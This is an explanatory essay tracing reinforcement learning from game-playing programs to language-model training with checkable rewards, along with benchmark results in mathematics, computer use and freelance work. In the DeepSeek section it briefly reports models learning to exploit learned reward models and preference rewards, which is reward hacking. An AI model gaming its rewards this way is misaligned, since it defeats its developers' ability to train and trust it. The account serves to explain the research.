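Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that the field's several years of reinforcement learning on games were "a bit of a misstep", which OpenAI also made while he worked there. He doubted at the time that games would lead to general intelligence, and wanted to build a program that does useful work on a computer, as an accountant does. His own project, part of Universe, also failed. In his view, both efforts tried to build a complete agent before they had a network with good representations, internal descriptions of the world that make new tasks easier to learn. Programs that now operate computers start from a language model, which already has such representations.

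Patel objected that animals learn about the world without first being given a library. Karpathy replied that evolution equips animals with much of what they need before birth. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned by trial and error. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", the practical substitute available to engineers. Patel was not fully convinced, because evolution seems to pass on a way of learning more than knowledge itself.

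Karpathy's account fits Universe, where rewards were rare, better than it fits Go. AlphaGo Zero built its own representations from self-play, because every game had a winner and so gave it a training signal. His complaint is stronger on how widely such learning applies, since what AlphaGo Zero learned was useful only in Go.

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues that skills learned in games failed to transfer because the programs lacked prior knowledge. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment where the program practises, and the priors, meaning what the program knows before it starts. Researchers had long concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then turned to environments, expecting that a good enough algorithm could master all digital work once it had been turned into a game. It beat Dota and trained a robot hand, but skills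 from one environment did not carry over to another, and its programs never came close to using a computer well. Yao concludes that the missing part was the priors, which came from language pretraining, a method unrelated to reinforcement learning.

Yao's own earlier work complicates this. In 2019 he built a program on the language model GPT-2 to play text adventure games, but it needed millions of steps of practice to improve at one game and then could not play a new one. Yao thinks it also needed to reason in words before acting, for example by working out that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may hold a weapon. In the standard theory, such reasoning should make learning harder, because it adds an unlimited number of actions that change nothing in the game. He compares it to adding endless empty boxes to a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. His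 explanation is that pretraining on similar boxes lets a model pick the ones worth opening, but he admits that he can't fully make sense of it.

Yao ranks priors above algorithms by looking back at which projects succeeded. He describes no experiment that varies the three parts separately, and the later projects had better algorithms and far more compute as well as language models.

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human data has made language models remarkably general, but argue that it also limits them. A model that imitates people, they argue, has no way to discover what people don't already know. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge in human data is "rapidly approaching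 a limit". To get past that limit, Silver and Sutton expect programs to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of in one training run. Sutton made a related argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay credits AI's biggest advances to large amounts of computing with little built-in human knowledge.

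Silver and Sutton's best example is Go, where AlphaGo Zero soon overtook the network that DeepMind had trained to imitate people. The limit on learning from human data is less obvious for text, since a model trained on the work of millions of specialists can combine more knowledge than any one of them has. The example also depends on Go's exact scoring, which let AlphaGo Zero improve beyond human play and is rarely available outside games. In two of the three fields they name, mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer.

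These views conflict less than they seem to. Karpathy and Yao explain why programs needed human data to get started, while Silver and Sutton focus on how programs will improve beyond it. The first AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by self-play. The two sides disagree about whether starting from human data will also prove unnecessary outside Go.

Silver has since left DeepMind to test this. He founded his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion and was basing its plans mainly on AlphaZero. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing,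 according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) describes its September hires, several of them from DeepMind, and its aim of reaching superintelligence with the methods that had worked in games. In April it had no established product, Exame noted, so for now its valuation mostly reflects investors' confidence in Silver's record with games.

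## 2024 to 2026: exactly scored training returns in mathematics and code

From 2024, developers increasingly added a training stage for language models in which a program checked the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems. The Allen Institute for AI named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. The method brought back the automatic right-or-wrong scores that game programs had learned from, but the learner was now a network already trained on trillions of words.

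### How the training works

OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a procedure that repeats four steps:

- give the model a problem and have it write several complete solutions (DeepSeek used 16), with some randomness so that they differ;
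- have a program compare each final answer with an answer key, or run each piece of code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure;
- compare each reward with the average for the group;
- adjust the network's weights to make the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

The third step gives each solution a number A, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

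A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 466, and a common mistake, counting the multiples of 15 twice, gives 532. If 4 of the 16 solutions end in 466, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an A of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Other groups give different values:

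| Correct solutions out of 16 | Average reward | A if correct | A if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on the model, and once the model usually succeeds, its failures have the larger effect. If every solution to a problem gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens when the model never solves a problem, just as DQN found no reward to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge.

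Every word of a solution gets the same A, so a solution that reaches 466 through two mistakes that cancel out earns full credit. The method therefore needs many solutions to separate good reasoning from luck, as a chess program needs many games. DeepSeek also limited how much one batch could change the model and added a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting model, R1-Zero, received no human examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek only asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the requested format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had found that, during long training, a model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

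On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both of the later scores are well above the average for human entrants. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games, 4.9 million, in its three-day run.

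R1-Zero's solutions became much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but the model may have learned some of it from its pretraining text. Guo and colleagues note that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and a later round of training that included learned preference rewards. It used those rewards for only the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer. R1 improved little at software engineering, where tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did not train on such tasks at scale. Tests may also accept faulty programs,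 so code is scored less exactly than chess.

By DeepSeek's figures, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, roughly 4% of what pretraining the base model had taken. The share has since grown at some companies. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining and had extended its checkable problems well beyond mathematics and code. Most leading developers now use some version of the method, but few publish enough to show how much of their computing goes to it.

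### What replaces the rules, the score and the opponent

The new training resembles AlphaZero's. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs, are even closer to AlphaZero in some ways.

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves | None: any text is legal | Rules of formal proof | A programming language |
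| Score | Result of the game | Answer key or tests | Proof checker | Scoring program for each problem |
| Opponent | A copy of itself | Average of the group | None | Earlier programs |
| Search | Tree search | None | Tree search | Repeated changes to good programs |
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained model | Pretrained model and human proofs | Finished language models |

R1-Zero's training compares each solution with the group average, which rises as the model improves, much as an opponent in self-play gets stronger. A solution that once scored well above the average therefore earns less credit later. MuZero competed against its own past results in a similar way when it learned to compress video. But AlphaZero's opponent also creates harder positions as it gets stronger. A fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't get harder, so a model that can solve them all stops learning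 from it.

Pretraining made this kind of training possible by giving models some initial successes to learn from. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of chess ends in a result, but random text almost never contains the answer to a competition problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has about an 81% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 tries. A model that solves it once in a million tries would need about 60,000 such groups, on average, to get one success.

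Chess provides good evidence of how much language models depend on pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models on chess by reinforcement learning, using a separate network to score each move. All of them stopped improving well below the level of human experts. The paper suggests that their pretraining included too little chess to build on. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found the same plateau in another model, although training reduced its illegal moves and stopped it from announcing false checkmates. Like AlphaZero, which mastered chess starting from random play, these models had exact rules and unlimited practice available. But they did not have AlphaZero's search or its 44 million games, so the results don't rule out stronger play with much more training.

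Chess models can also be used to study how to divide computing between pretraining and later practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained small models on human chess and then had them practise on puzzles. The best share of computing to spend on pretraining fell as the models scaled up. None had more than a billion weights, and the paper cautions that the trend may not hold for larger models.

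### When random rewards work too

Exact scoring may not account for all of the improvement from this kind of training, because at least one model also improved when its rewards were random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such training, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

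One explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On newer problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the model's starting score was probably too low because the test's format was unfamiliar, which almost any kind of training could correct.

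*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) favours another explanation, that random rewards combined with the usual limits on each update make a model's likely answers even more likely. This helps when those answers are mostly right. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so their results are hard to compare. They give good reason to distrust a gain that appears only in Qwen models on an old test, but they don't explain R1-Zero's improvement, which came from a different model on a much harder competition.

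### AlphaProof

An answer key can confirm that a final answer, such as 466, is right but not that the reasoning is sound. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check the reasoning too. A person or program writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software verifies every step.

Proving a theorem in Lean is much like playing a one-player game. The position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved, and a move is a command called a tactic. Suppose a and b are even and the goal is to prove that a + b is even. One tactic replaces a with 2m and b with 2n. Another gives m + n as half of the sum, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) to prove, and a third proves this by algebra. Lean rejects illegal tactics and shows what remains to be proved after legal ones, so it is a perfect simulator of formal proof.

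AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, used a network to suggest tactics and estimate how much work remained. It explored the tactics with a tree search based on AlphaZero's. Some tactics split a theorem into several parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof scored such a position by its hardest part, much as minimax scores a position by the opponent's strongest reply.

Lean supplies rules and a score but no opponent to keep the practice challenging, so DeepMind needed a large supply of problems. Thomas Hubert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a language model had translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations changed the meaning, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants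 and trained on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. This score somewhat overstates the programs' performance relative to the contestants', because people had translated the problems into Lean for them, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had nine hours.

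A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the normal time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, and people graded the proofs. AlphaProof had applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics more completely than any earlier system, but these general language models did better at the same contest. Exactly scored problems probably contributed to their training, though neither company has published enough to show how much.

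### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, looks for a better program for one particular problem. Someone first writes a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. The system then repeats a loop:

- pick some of the best programs so far and show them, with their scores, to a language model;
- have the language model propose changes;
- run the changed program and score it;
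- keep it for later rounds if it is good or usefully different.

AlphaEvolve accumulates improvements in a collection of programs without changing the language model's weights, so it isn't a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This suits problems where one good answer is enough, such as finding an efficient schedule, because the system doesn't have to learn a skill that works on other problems. Wei used AlphaEvolve as his main public example of what easy verification makes possible.

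AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The saving grows when a computer applies the method repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds require (48/49)^6 times as many multiplications as the older method, or about 12% fewer, although additions and memory use also affect speed.

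DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The company also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Outsiders can confirm the mathematical results more easily, because anyone can recompute the scores.

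### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI system scored 55% on a set of basic word problems in 2021, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2025 the harder tests used research-level problems.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, may take a specialist days. The first and last scores below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The others come from Epoch AI's posts and The Decoder's reports.

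| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Automatic scoring is only as reliable as the problems, answer key and grading program behind it, and the original FrontierMath problems contained many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the institute found its grading program at fault on one Tier 4 problem and another problem misstated. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed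 errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

Part of the jump in scores after GPT-5.4 Pro came from these corrections, since a right answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 problems. If it had also deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored about 70% on the new set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5, so the newer models did better even under this generous assumption.

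OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

By 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a replacement set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. They have no answer key, so a system has to prove or disprove a Lean version of each within a fixed budget.

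OpenAI had already begun to report solutions to open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's August announcement of ten results with Lean proofs, including better limits on how densely spheres can pack. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. One of its researchers said the company had tried other major problems without success. In October, Mint reported that another OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, and then several hundred other open problems.

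Lean makes such claims easier to check, but it only verifies the statement it is given. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the headline, and to read any proof not written in Lean. The scores also don't show how much of the progress came from exactly scored training, since better pretraining and other changes improved the models at the same time.

### Does practice at games improve other reasoning?

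Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the same language model can both play games and answer mathematics questions, so researchers can now measure directly whether training on one improves performance on the other.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three small games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. From each result, the method subtracted the average for that game and player position. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, for example, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning and their scores on other tests fell.

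The team then tested the models on eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
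| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for the first three models, which had only pretraining or something close to it, and small for the last two, which had already learned to answer questions. This suggests that self-play partly taught the models to use abilities they already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

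The experiments with random rewards suggest that Qwen models might have improved anyway. Liu and colleagues tested this by training against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. Training against fixed opponents helped at first, but the model stopped improving once it had learned to exploit them. These results make it less likely that the gains came from formatting alone. However, the study did not compare training on games with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

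Later work has tried other games and rewards. *MARSHAL* (2025) added cooperative games and tested its models in groups that debate or work together. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that winning doesn't distinguish generally useful reasoning from tricks that work in one game, so it gives an extra reward for generally useful reasoning. It reports its strongest gains in competition mathematics.

Puzzles and chess have given weaker results. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trained a model on seven types of logic puzzle and tested it on mathematics, where it had scored 44.5% before training. Six types raised the score by 0.4 to 2.3 points, one lowered it by 0.6, and all seven together raised it by 3.7. *ChessArena* (2025) found that a model trained on chess improved on one mathematics competition and one set of logic puzzles but changed little on other tests. Imitating chess games sometimes made the model worse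 at code.

A model may also do well at a game without reasoning that could transfer to other tasks. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) built a model with 25 million weights that could only solve chess puzzles. It beat several much larger chess-trained language models on beginners' puzzles, which suggests that matching familiar patterns is enough to score well on them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, made the comparison that SPIRAL lacked. A language model wrote 26 new games, and a second model programmed each one again from its description to catch errors. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games, and smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning. Other copies learned from the same teacher's work on SPIRAL's three games or on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. The scores are averages over 13 tests:

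| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher, and only 0.3 to 2.8 points came from self-play. When Li and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, the score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, far below its starting score. So the models mainly learned from the game reasoning of the teacher, a stronger model that had already been trained on mathematics. Compared with training on ordinary problems, training on the new games gave scores 1.7 to 3.3 points higher on three models and 5.8 points lower on Mistral-Nemo.

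The Mistral-Nemo result is also the closest to a failed replication of SPIRAL. The model's score fell from 43.1 to 42.7 after it was trained to imitate play of the three original games, and self-play on them raised it only to 42.9. SPIRAL's models went straight to self-play without the imitation step, so this was not an exact replication.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the same reinforcement learning method, without a teacher, to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. The original model solved 56.0% of 3,100 new reasoning puzzles. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, on mathematics to 62.3% and on games to 63.5%.

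Training on games led training on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The interval accounts for the choice of puzzles but not for variation between training runs. A hundred mathematics problems is also very few compared with DeepSeek's training. Some of the puzzles were games, which may have favoured the model trained on games. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the models on competition mathematics and real software repairs, the changes were too uncertain to show whether any of the training had helped.

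## 2025 and 2026: how far open-world tasks lag behind

By September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In July, the best system tested did acceptable work on fewer than one in six real freelance projects. The difference between these scores is a poor measure of the gap between the two domains, because each test's designers chose how hard to make it. Comparing the domains requires a unit that applies to both.

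### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of known length and fits a curve, which we can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and an invented b of 0.8, the model would complete about 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour ones.

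In July 2025 METR compared AI time horizons on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video, self-driving and simulated robots. The horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. Many coding and reasoning horizons were an hour or longer, while the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about two minutes. The rates of improvement differed much less, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months and a median of about four months.

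A domain can therefore be far behind and still improve just as fast. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so if two domains both double every four months, the weaker one reaches any given level about 27 months after the stronger one, and the ratio between them stays the same. If the weaker one doubles only every 17 months, it falls further behind, growing 1.6-fold in a year while the other grows eightfold.

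Ease of checking doesn't explain the largest gap in the comparison. METR's main computer-use benchmark, OSWorld, consists of short tasks such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. A program checks the results, so OSWorld is about as easy to score as code with tests. An early version of the comparison put Tesla's self-driving software at roughly the same level as programming, although driving is an open-world task and a crash is expensive. But an hour of driving mostly repeats the same few skills, so it may not be comparable to an hour of programming. The comparison also leaves out work that nobody has found a way to score, where we expect the longest lag.

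METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons will vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also notes that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new employee or contractor could do in eight hours without an experienced colleague's knowledge of the job. For software tasks, METR (2026) found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth since 2024. By May 2026 these tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

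### Computer work that takes an afternoon

AI systems caught up quickly on short computer tasks. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a corrected version.

The benchmark's developers at XLANG Lab then published a much harder one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier claim, and a new email may arrive partway through and change what it should do. The websites are copies that the developers run themselves, so each attempt can start from the same state. A simulated user answers questions if the system asks them.

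The developers score the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs do most of the checking. A language model judges things like whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. The best system in June, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

These two figures show how uneven its work was. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in ten million. Instead, it finished a fifth of the tasks and left many others partly done. The systems usually managed individual steps but forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their results. In the developers' breakdown by task length, no model completed any task that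 took people more than 163 minutes.

Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for AI systems, has collected later results:

| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
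| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not published | 72.6% |

The rows don't form a reliable trend because the test varied. The developers revised the tasks and grading in August, Anthropic made further changes for its own test, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. Such differences can affect scores considerably. Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks, but Anthropic's figure is 39.6%, according to Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools. The rate of full completion has probably risen since June, but it's hard to say by how much.

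Scores are somewhat higher on Agents' Last Exam, which also tests long professional tasks but relies less on graphical programs. The exam's graders compare the finished files with hidden reference answers, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a best pass rate of 45.9% on 122 tasks.

### Freelance projects and office work

Some work has no final state that a program can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. An AI system gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

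Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses the majority verdict of three evaluators, who judge each project as a whole. The team had first tried scoring projects against a detailed list of requirements, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. RLI reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. That is high for this kind of judgement, but when nearly all the work is bad, evaluators can agree most of the time just by rejecting it.

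In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which would be 38 projects. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that this figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, and that it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others.

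Better models caused only part of this sixfold rise. The first systems could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. Fable 5 also had more professional software and a second copy of the model that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out.

Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models need only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. A single time horizon therefore describes freelance work badly, even though it fits programming well.

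*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI, which had created the test, reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

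In October 2025, the best systems were close to professionals on GDPval and succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People judged both, so the difference must come mostly from the work and the standard of success. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which resemble a language model's training data more than a 3D model of a ring does. GDPval graders chose the better of two pieces of work, whereas Remote Labor Index evaluators rejected anything a client would not accept.

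Both tests probably make AI systems look closer to replacing people than they are. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tests' tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to the client, physical work, or waiting to see whether the result is good. Improving a website's position in search results, for example, can take months to evaluate. The designers needed projects they could judge in a reasonable time, so they left out some of the work that is hardest to check.

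### A robot that makes espresso

Robots still practise in real time, but they have become more dependable since OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. In November 2025, *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, a paper from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, described a method for improving robots through practice. The company's robots made espresso drinks, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

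The robot starts with a network trained on human demonstrations and then practises the task itself. People take control when it is about to fail, and mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how close the robot is to finishing. If an action brings the robot closer than expected, training makes similar actions more likely. The second network works like an evaluation function in chess, except that people judge the final result.

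On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The company's own staff judged the results, and each robot practised a particular task with particular equipment, so we can't infer how well the robots would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test exploration, planning and memory in games the player has never seen.

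*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores systems by comparing the number of actions they use on each level with a human baseline. Exploratory actions count, so a system that wins after exploring for a long time still gets a low score. Later levels can build on what the player learned on earlier ones.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
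| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

People can solve all of these games. The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers, and its score rose to 99.9%. The lower figure is the right one to compare with earlier models because it comes from the foundation's standard setup. But the large difference suggests that much of the remaining problem was keeping track of what had happened, and that better software around the model could solve this.

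Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a program with fixed rules and an exact score, so it is as easy to check as an Atari game. The best model still scored almost nothing in March. Agent57 could practise the Atari games for as long as it needed, but a system taking this test can't practise on the hidden games beforehand. In six months, models became much better at learning a new game during play. Developers may have trained them on similar games, which are easy to produce, but we can't tell from the scores how much that contributed.

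### Language models at chess and Pokémon

Chess is the clearest case of general models trailing specialised ones. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to o3 because it kept attempting illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player.

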